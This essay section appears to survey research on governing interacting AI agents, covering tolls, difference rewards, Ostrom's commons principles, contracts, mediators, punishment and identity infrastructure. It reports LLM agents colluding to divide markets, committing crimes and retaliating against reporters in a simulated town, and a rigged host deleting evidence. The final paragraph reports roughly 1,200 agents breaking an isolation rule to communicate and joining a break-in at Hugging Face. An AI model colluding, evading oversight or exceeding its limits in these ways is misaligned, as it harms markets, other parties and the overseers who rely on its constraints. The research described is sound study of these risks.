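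Trade among automated firms had hardly begun, since organisations still rarely connected their agents on purpose, as Reid and colleagues found.

Laboratory evidence for selection is good, but its strength outside the laboratory is disputed. In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of the threat from AI that can evolve, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that such systems are still "domesticated, not feral". Boudry's comparison with breeding is apt because people still decide which agents to keep. That control is only partly reassuring, since the simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study also chose their own agents and got poor results.

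When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, a collapse in the importance of human work was still a forecast, and labour's share of US GDP had been steady for over a century. They suggest tracking that share alongside AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Oil states offer some evidence that governments neglect citizens they don't need, but people still run those states and staff their armies.

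Only argument supports the final steps, in which people see that they are losing control and cannot regain it. The selection experiments include no voters, courts or regulators who could change the rules partway through, so they cannot test whether such changes could restore human control.

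## Rules and institutions that change the collective outcome

The same agents can help or harm one another depending on the rules they act under. Some rules change what an agent gains from a choice, as a road toll does, and others make a choice impossible. Both kinds need someone who knows enough to write the rule and someone with the power to enforce it.

### A toll on the narrow road

On Pigou's two roads, all 1,000 drivers crowd onto the narrow one, which then takes as long as the wide one. If x drivers take the narrow road, the drivers' total travel time in minutes is:

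total = x × x/1,000 + (1,000 − x)

One more driver on the narrow road adds about 2x/1,000 to the first term and subtracts 1 from the second. The total is lowest where these changes cancel out, at x = 500. Half of the 2x/1,000 is the added driver's own travel time, and the other half is the delay to the x drivers already there, who each lose a thousandth of a minute. With 500 drivers on the road, that delay totals half a minute.

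The right toll is therefore the money value of half a minute. With 500 drivers on it, the narrow road takes half a minute and the toll is worth another half minute. The total is one minute, the same as the wide road, so nobody gains by switching. With 600 drivers the total would be 1.1 minutes and some would leave, and with 400 it would be 0.9 minutes and others would join.

The toll alone does not make drivers better off, because each still bears a cost worth 1 minute. The gain is the toll revenue, worth 500 × 0.5 = 250 minutes. If the operator shares it equally among all 1,000 drivers, each driver's net cost falls to 0.75 minutes.

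A charge also works at the booking server, where flooding raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. If the charge for flooding is 2, an agent does better by holding back. It gets 2 instead of 1 when the other agent holds back, and 0 instead of −1 when the other floods. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the term "effective game" for the payoffs agents face once such penalties are included.

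An operator setting a toll needs to know how delay grows with traffic and how much drivers value a minute, which varies between them. A toll that keeps poorer people off a road may hardly affect richer people. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) note in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that reviews of real road pricing find its benefits exceed its costs. But most of the benefit comes from people driving less, which depends on good public transport, and it is less clear that tolls move drivers to better routes. Software that compares exact costs may respond to tolls more as the theory predicts.

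A toll adds a mild form of global coordination to a system that has no central director, because someone has chosen total travel time as the thing to reduce. But the operator does not need to know where anyone is going, and drivers still choose their own roads.

### Paying agents for the difference they make

In the early 2000s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two researchers at NASA, studied how to reward many learning agents so that they serve a common goal. One of their solutions, now known as the difference reward, pays each agent the value of the whole system with that agent minus its value without it:

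reward of agent i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Suppose three agents each choose one of two archives to search. Archive A holds findings worth 12 and archive B findings worth 3, and one agent is enough to find everything in an archive. If the agents at an archive share its value equally, all three go to A and get 4 each, since moving to B would earn only 3. The findings in B, worth 3, go undiscovered. Difference rewards change this:

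| Arrangement | Value of the system | Reward for each agent at A | Reward for each agent at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at A | 12 | 0 | – |
| Two at A, one at B | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| One at A, two at B | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Three at B | 3 | – | 0 |

When all three are at A, none of them adds anything, so any one of them gains by moving to B. Once one has moved, none of them can do better by switching.

This works because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in agent i's action that raises its reward raises the value of the system by the same amount. A toll equal to the delay a driver causes gives the same incentive, since the driver then bears the whole increase in travel time.

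Agents can still get stuck in a bad arrangement that they can improve only by changing together. The four agents that sent files between three data centres by indirect routes took 10 seconds in total instead of 4. No agent can lower that total by switching routes alone, so the arrangement would remain an equilibrium under difference rewards.

The method also needs a lot of information. Someone has to measure the value of the whole system, observe what every agent did, and estimate what would have happened without each one. A company that trains its own agents in a simulation can run the simulation again with one agent removed. In a live market, the operator would need a good model of how everyone else would have done without a given agent.

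When agents have different owners, their rewards have to be real money. These rewards do not add up to the value created, so someone has to cover a shortfall or keep a surplus. The owners also have to agree on what counts as value, and sellers and customers would disagree about high prices.

### Steering with recommendations

Carissimo and colleagues asked whether information could replace payments. They put 100 to 900 Q-learning programs on Braess's network, where travellers do best if none uses the added link. Before each trip, a recommender sent every program one signal from a set of 3 to 93. The programs did not have to follow it. Each kept separate route estimates for every signal and chose the route that looked best under the signal it received.

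The recommender could see all these estimates, and it sent signals that led programs to take the better routes or made the link look worse than it was. Over 10,000 rounds, average journeys were consistently shorter than with random signals or none. When the recommender had many signals to choose from, they came close to the optimum. Sending each program the same signal every time had no effect.

This is a weak substitute for a toll. The recommender had to read every program's internal estimates, which a rival company would be unlikely to allow. Carissimo and colleagues describe the method as "tricking" the programs. An agent that knew the true travel times would ignore the signals and keep using the link.

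### Ostrom's principles for a commons

Tolls, rewards and recommendations all come from an operator. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied users of shared resources who made their own rules, often over centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Ostrom drew eight principles from the systems that lasted.

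Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that owners can copy their agents, replace them or give them new identities, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce. This affects some of Ostrom's principles much more than others:

1. *Clear boundaries around the resource and its users.* A limit of 10 tonnes per boat fails if an owner can launch 50 more boats for nothing. The limit has to apply to owners, so someone must know who owns each agent.
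2. *Rules that fit local conditions.* This survives. Software can adjust a limit within seconds, and may have to when agents send 30 requests a second.
3. *A say in the rules for those they affect.* With one vote per agent, whoever ran the most copies would win. Votes have to belong to principals.
4. *Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them.* Software can log every action, which is more than any village could do. But a log is only as honest as whoever keeps it, and it may not reveal that a message was misleading.
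5. *Sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences.* An agent that returns under a new name is always a first offender, so penalties have to follow the owner.
6. *Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.* A program could judge a complaint in seconds, but agents could also file thousands of them. A filing fee would discourage honest complaints too.
7. *Freedom from outside authorities to make rules.* Copying and speed hardly matter here, but the law does. When boats agree to catch less, they save the fishery, whereas competition law forbids sellers to agree to produce less.
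8. *Small groups nested within larger ones.* This suits agents well. A platform can stop a flood of requests at once and leave slower questions to an industry body or a court.

Boundaries, votes and sanctions all depend on linking agents to their owners. Most experiments avoid the difficulty of making this link by letting each agent keep one name throughout, so they probably overstate how well reputation and punishment would work in an open system.

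### Contracts, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* compared several rules across four social dilemmas and six language models. The game at the booking server illustrates the two most successful.

Suppose the two agents sign a contract under which whoever floods the server pays the other 2. If B holds back, A earns 3 − 2 = 1 by flooding and 2 by holding back. If B floods, A earns 0 + 2 = 2 by holding back and 1 by flooding, because the two payments cancel out. Each agent therefore earns more by holding back whatever the other does, so both hold back and neither pays.

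A mediator is a program that decides for any agent that delegates to it. It could hold back for both agents if both delegate, and flood on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent that stays out so that it can flood alone then gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got by delegating.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% (the payoff when everyone defects) to 100% (the payoff when everyone cooperates).

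| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, cooperation can be stable under any of these rules if agents see enough of one another's past behavior. But agents used reputations poorly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

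The rules also changed the effect of selection. When simulated users moved to whichever models earned more, the result fell to 2% with no added rule but rose to at least 99% with repeated play, mediators or contracts. Selection favours whatever the rules reward, and the added rules rewarded cooperation. They would also reward cooperation within a cartel, and *CoopEval* warns that the methods could help agents collude against everyone else.

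Contracts did much worse in a more realistic market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents produced and bartered three goods. Each agent needed the two goods it could not make, but its trading partner could take a delivery and send nothing back. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table compares what honest agents earned over 200 rounds with what they earned when they could only talk.

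| Added rule | Change in honest agents' earnings |
|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out trades for both sides | +29% |
| Freedom to cut and form trading links, with public reputation scores | +12% |
| An automatic regulator that issues fines and suspensions | +7% |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | −7% |
| Public reputation scores alone | −9% |
| A court with a filing fee | −30% |
| Paying to punish others | −43% |

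The contracts in *CoopEval* covered a whole game, and the software applied them automatically. In Ng and Shen's market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for a trade and then deliver. Agents refused many contracts or let them lapse, and they broke 21% of those that came due. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, so a rule that works in theory can fail because it is too much trouble to use.

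Reputation seems to help more when agents can act on it by choosing their partners. Scores raised earnings only when agents could also drop a partner. Ng and Shen also cite work by Fu and colleagues in which the cooperation rate rose from 19% to 85% once agents could cut links to defectors.

However, Ng and Shen ran each rule only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. They later tested the mediator against saboteurs, using six versions of the saboteurs' prompt. The most damaging version cut honest agents' earnings by 13%, but the first version raised them by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that saboteurs using the first version gave honest agents more chances to trade, but the increase could also be chance.

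### When punishment works

Paying to punish others did worst. A possible explanation from theory is that everyone benefits when someone punishes a cheater, but only the punisher pays, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to others.

Punishment also affects people and language models differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which each player has 20 tokens a round. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, while agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose each round between a group that could punish and one that could not. Ng and Shen report that models without extended reasoning contributed 69–94%, while OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed 27–63%.

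Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested punishment in a simulated town where ten agents, all running a Grok model, could work, vote, steal, intimidate, punch and commit arson. A victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report led to a penalty. Reports succeeded 42% of the time when proof depended on witnesses, and 92% of the time when every action left a signed entry in a shared record. There were 118 crimes in total with the record and 154 without it, although one of the five pairs of runs had more crimes with the record.

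The penalties did not stop the worst offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

This is weaker evidence against punishment than it seems, because crime still paid. A penalty deters an agent that weighs gains against losses only if:

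chance of a report × chance of proof × penalty > gain from the crime

Intimidation gained 80 points of influence and carried a penalty of 210. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was only about 69 even if every reported crime was proven. The penalty would have had to be over 240 to make intimidation unprofitable. Anchor's profile also included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", which no fine could change. A real owner who kept paying fines might rewrite the instruction.

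Blocking crimes was more effective. When the software refused every attempt at the four listed crimes, none took place. In another version, agents could commit each crime a limited number of times, and in one run they used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. Blocking therefore works only if the list covers every harmful action. It also does little against tacit collusion, because sellers must be free to charge high prices.

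### Fining firms that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested fines as a way to deter collusion. Agents for two firms repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products. They could collude without communicating if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, an automatic regulator monitored how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and it could suspend a firm. Firms that returned to competition earned credits against later fines.

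Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with the regulator. The regulator reduced average collusion for all six combinations of models. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

These fines probably worked better than the penalties in the simulated town because they did not depend on victims' reports and took away what the agents were told to maximise. But the study may overstate the benefit, because it measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, which were also the main things the regulator penalised. Firms could have learned to stay below the regulator's limits while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed limits, and they tested only markets with two firms.

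### When the referee cheats

All these experiments assume an honest referee. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens without one. They divided ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town. When this host was honest, there were no crimes. They then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against the others. Its agents committed 71 crimes in five runs. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports.

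In another version, each organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it. The same tricks then led to no crimes or false convictions.

As Hyland-Wood and colleagues say, that result follows almost directly from the design, and two of them helped invent the protocol they tested. The arrangement also lets any organisation block another's legitimate actions, and two that lied together could presumably convict an agent of the third. Still, it partly answers the worry that rules need a central ruler, because several parties can enforce a rule together without trusting any one of them to do it, although they first have to agree on the rule.

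The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, but none proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it.

### Identity and shared infrastructure

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that agents need the equivalent of traffic lights and speed cameras. Training an agent to behave well is like teaching someone to drive. It helps, but it does not settle who goes first at a junction. They propose systems outside the agents that would do three jobs:

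- **Attribution** links an agent to a person or company and certifies facts about it, such as which tools it can use.
- **Interaction** gives agents separate channels to websites, ways to communicate and make binding commitments, and points at which a person can intervene.
- **Response** lets people and agents report incidents and undo harmful actions.

Attribution, which means checking who someone is and then tying that identity to an agent or its actions, would do most to restore Ostrom's principles. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only for legal action, much as a number plate identifies a driver only to those with access to the register. Platforms could then set limits per owner, and penalties would still apply after an agent changed its name. Owners could still hide behind several companies, but setting up a company costs more than copying an agent.

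An identity scheme is useful only if other parties recognise it, which makes it hard to start. Tools for undoing actions help even if only one company adopts them, so Chan and colleagues suggest that developers with few resources might begin with those tools.

Such systems could also entrench large firms. A certificate that costs the same for everyone is hardest for small developers to afford, and a company that runs both a marketplace and its own agents could set standards that favor itself. Websites faced a similar problem with the certificates that browsers use to check secure connections, until the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free in 2015. But proving that an agent is safe costs far more than proving who controls a website. Identity checks can also protect smaller users. Lee and colleagues suggest that if wealthy users' agents keep taking scarce appointment slots, a platform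 could cap how many each user gets. To enforce a cap, the platform would need a reliable way to tell users apart.

### Economies with a partial barrier

Some agents could trade in a market of their own, where mistakes would do less harm. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. Permeability is low if a company's agents bid for computing time with credits that nobody can exchange for money. If the agents can sell the credits, permeability is higher, and a crash in the sandbox costs people real money.

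A completely sealed market would be useless because its results would never reach anyone. Designers therefore need to choose how much can pass in and out of the market, and to set those limits in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash worked because the exchange had installed the mechanism for it beforehand.

People also tend to get around barriers. If credits are valuable, people will find ways to trade them outside the market, so an operator would have to watch for unofficial sales.

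### Institutions designed for agents

Törnberg argues that researchers should design institutions for agents from scratch and test them, and proposes seven principles. Agents that benefit from a common good should contribute to it, those with authority should have to answer for their decisions, and separate bodies should do jobs that call for different kinds of judgement. The other four concern independent opinions, correcting errors, human control over goals, and revising the rules when they fail.

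Törnberg's main example is a scientific journal for AI researchers. Agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them, so their operators would earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit. The journal would judge whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important. Reviewers would come from different operators and, if possible, different model families, and would record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Törnberg runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which applies five of the principles.

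Each rule gives operators something new to exploit. They could collect credits by submitting superficial reviews or approve one another's papers, and newcomers without credits might struggle to get started. The journal could have reviewers check the reviews, but that adds to the work the credits were meant to cover. Ng and Shen also cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts cannot cover every situation, no set of rules can fully close the gap between selfish play and the best result, but agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can.

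Institutions that work for people may also fail with agents, as Törnberg accepts. The option to punish helped people but not agents. *CoopEval* cites an experiment suggesting that people give more when third parties repay their generosity than when the recipient does, yet *CoopEval*'s own agents cooperated much less when they had to rely on reputation. Törnberg therefore proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules and comparing the results. This is much easier with agents than with people, because researchers can start every group with identical members.

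Such tests would also have to look for rules that agents develop among themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the official rule was that they had to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.
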